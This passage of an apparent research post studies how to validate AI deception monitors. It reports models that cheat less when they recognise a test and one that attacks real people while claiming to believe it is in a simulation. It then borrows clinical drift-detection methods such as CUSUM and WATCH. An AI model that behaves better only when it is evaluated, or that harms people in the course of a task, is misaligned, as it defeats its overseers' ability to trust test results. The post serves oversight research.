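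According to cheema, Anthropic's internal investigations found Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware (aware of their own circumstances) of its recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that models' awareness of tests affects its confidence in their safety, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. A score of 6 links the awareness to a choice, but the percentage doesn't show whether the model would have chosen better or worse without it.

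Discarding the runs in which a model mentions testing would not solve the problem, because the remaining runs would still include many in which the model had recognized the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 likewise states that the model does not always verbalize its awareness.

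A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes what the model is told about the test. peralice took a task on which models often cheat and began the prompt with a line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice chose this line because it was the most telling of several changes in an earlier test, and used a single artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

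*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in two environments, safety evaluations and comparable decisions in production. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposed to measure changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect objectives moved the results in opposite directions.

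These results may be compatible with peralice's, because the added line identifies agent behavior as what is being measured, which reveals part of the objective. If so, the results depend on what the model believes is being scored, and a developer cannot assume that test results are always too favorable.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its stated belief therefore does not fully explain its behavior, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend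 treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model's recognition of tests can affect a deception probe in two ways. If recognition only makes deception rarer in tests, P(activations | deception) may stay the same, in which case the detection rate carries over to real use. The developer would still need the base rate in real use, which the tests don't measure. If recognition also changes the model's internal state while it deceives, the probe may have learned a pattern that occurs only in tests. A developer could distinguish the two by comparing the probe's readings on deceptive steps with and without a statement about the test's objective, then doing the same for honest steps. Labeled examples from real use would be better evidence, because a suspicious model may not believe a statement in its prompt.

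### Alarms that change the outcome

The third problem, shift caused by oversight itself, is familiar in hospitals. TREWS is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care, and its alerts prompt clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. If the treatment works, a patient correctly flagged as high-risk never goes into shock, and the prediction looks like an error in the hospital's records. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) works out when it is still possible to tell whether such a model has deteriorated.

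When people respond to an alarm by reducing the harm, the alarm becomes a cause of the target Y, which violates the assumption that no environment acts on the target. In the earlier example of a software monitor, suppose the rule based on X₁ raises an alarm whenever it predicts more than 10, and the company then halves the harm. A case with X₁ = 16 ends with an average harm of 8. If the company retrains the rule on cases where it raised an alarm, the weight on X₁ falls from 1 to 1/2. When X₁ is next 16, the new rule predicts 8 and raises no alarm, so the full harm of 16 occurs.

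Evaluating a model only on cases in which nobody intervened can bias the result, because these cases are not a random sample. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return to the hospital without extra care. Clinicians treat the 40 sickest, 32 of whom would have returned. Among the 60 untreated patients, 28 return, so the model's precision appears to be 47 percent when it is really 60 percent. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, note that when clinicians tend to treat patients with high predicted risk, estimates from observed outcomes make positive predictions look less reliable than they are and negative ones more reliable.

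The 2024 paper also lists biases that can make a model look better than it is. Hospitals may be more likely to readmit patients whom the model rated as high-risk, so the rating helps cause the readmission it predicts. Similarly, a grader who sees a monitor's alarm before reading the log could be more likely to confirm the alarm.

An alarm can also determine which cases get a label. In medicine, a positive test may be the reason a patient gets a biopsy. Suppose people investigate only the agent steps that a detector flags and count all others as honest. The detector's measured detection rate is then 100 percent, whether it catches 90 percent of deceptive steps or 45 percent. Checking a random sample of the unflagged steps would reveal the difference. If 1 percent of all steps are deceptive and 5 percent of honest steps are flagged, 1,000 unflagged steps contain about one deceptive step when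 the detector catches 90 percent and about six when it catches 45 percent.

Feng and colleagues' 2022 method avoids estimating how likely each patient was to get treatment, which is difficult because clinicians' trust in a model changes over time. It tracks the outcomes of untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. This works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
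- The decision is related to it, but the resulting bias at each level of prediction stays constant over time.

An automatic system that blocks an agent's actions with a probability that depends only on the monitor's score meets the first condition by design. A person who reads the log before blocking an action probably doesn't meet it, unless the developer records the information the person relied on and the analysis accounts for it. If a system blocks every action that scores above a threshold, no outcomes can be observed for those actions. Feng and colleagues' method still controls false alarms then, but it cannot detect deterioration among the blocked cases.

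Under the second condition, the bias cancels when we measure changes in risk. Suppose the true risk at a given prediction is 50 percent, but the rate among untreated patients is 40 percent. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 50 percent, the true risk has risen to 60 percent. The method fails if clinicians come to trust the model more and pick out the sickest patients for treatment more thoroughly. The rate among untreated patients could then fall to 30 percent without any change in the true risk.

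Both conditions also require that past outcomes not influence later ones once the prediction is known. Developers who keep updating a model therefore have to use one set of data to update it and another to monitor it.

The monitoring uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the simplest case, it adds up the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability for each patient. If the predictions are right, these differences average zero. If the model predicts 20 percent and the true rate becomes 30 percent, the expected sum over the next 200 patients is 20, about 3.5 times its standard deviation under a correct model. Because the start of a change is unknown, the procedure takes the largest sum over all possible starting points. It raises an alarm when that sum passes a limit set to keep the overall probability of a false alarm below a chosen level.

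Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was fixed. A version that they kept retraining adapted to the changes and stayed well calibrated. Retraining helped here because the procedure accounted for treatment, unlike the software company's retraining in the example above.

The 2024 paper considers what a hospital should track. Average precision is easy to interpret but can hide failures in subgroups. Checking that probabilities are accurate for every kind of patient is more sensitive, but a failure may affect only a tiny group, or show that the model was never well calibrated. The paper also compares ordinary records with data from patients whom the hospital assigns to treatment at random. Randomization breaks the link between alarm and treatment, but for a monitor of dangerous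 actions it would mean letting some of those actions through. A developer can more safely randomize which logs people review.

### Detecting a shift after deployment

*WATCH*, a 2025 method, monitors a deployed model for several kinds of shift. It extends the kind of betting test that Majumdar used during training, which checks whether the ranks of new cases are unevenly distributed. A standard version for predictions ranks each new case against earlier ones by the size of the model's prediction error.

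A change in the inputs alone can make these ranks uneven. Suppose 10 percent of the logs in the reference data are long, and the model makes larger errors on long logs. If half the logs in deployment are long, large errors become more common even though P(Y | X) is the same. *WATCH* therefore weights the comparison so that the reference data match the new mixture. Here, each long log in the reference data would count nine times as much as a short one. If only the mixture has changed, the ranks are then even again.

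If the bets still make money after this adjustment, *WATCH* raises an alarm and looks for the cause. The cause may be a change in P(Y | X), also known as concept shift, or an input shift so extreme that no weighting can correct for it, for instance because the reference data contain no long logs. A tuned policy that writes new kinds of responses could cause the second kind of alarm. In tests on real datasets, *WATCH* outperformed earlier methods and detected harmful shifts faster than direct tracking of standard risk measures.

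A pure base-rate shift would also count as concept shift for a deception probe, although the probe would only need to be corrected for the new base rate, not retrained. Comparing its readings separately for deceptive and honest steps would show whether it needs correction or retraining.

No method can detect a pure change in P(Y | X) without labels, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. Unlabeled logs are enough to estimate the weights and to notice unfamiliar inputs, but ranking prediction errors requires the true outcomes. In some applications these outcomes are recorded anyway, such as whether a patient returns within 30 days. For deception, each label may take an investigation, and if 1 percent of steps are deceptive, 1,000 random investigations yield about 10 examples. Investigating only the steps that set off an alarm would yield more, but the mix of labeled cases would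 then change whenever the detector or the reviewers' habits changed, which could trigger the test even if the monitored model had stayed the same.
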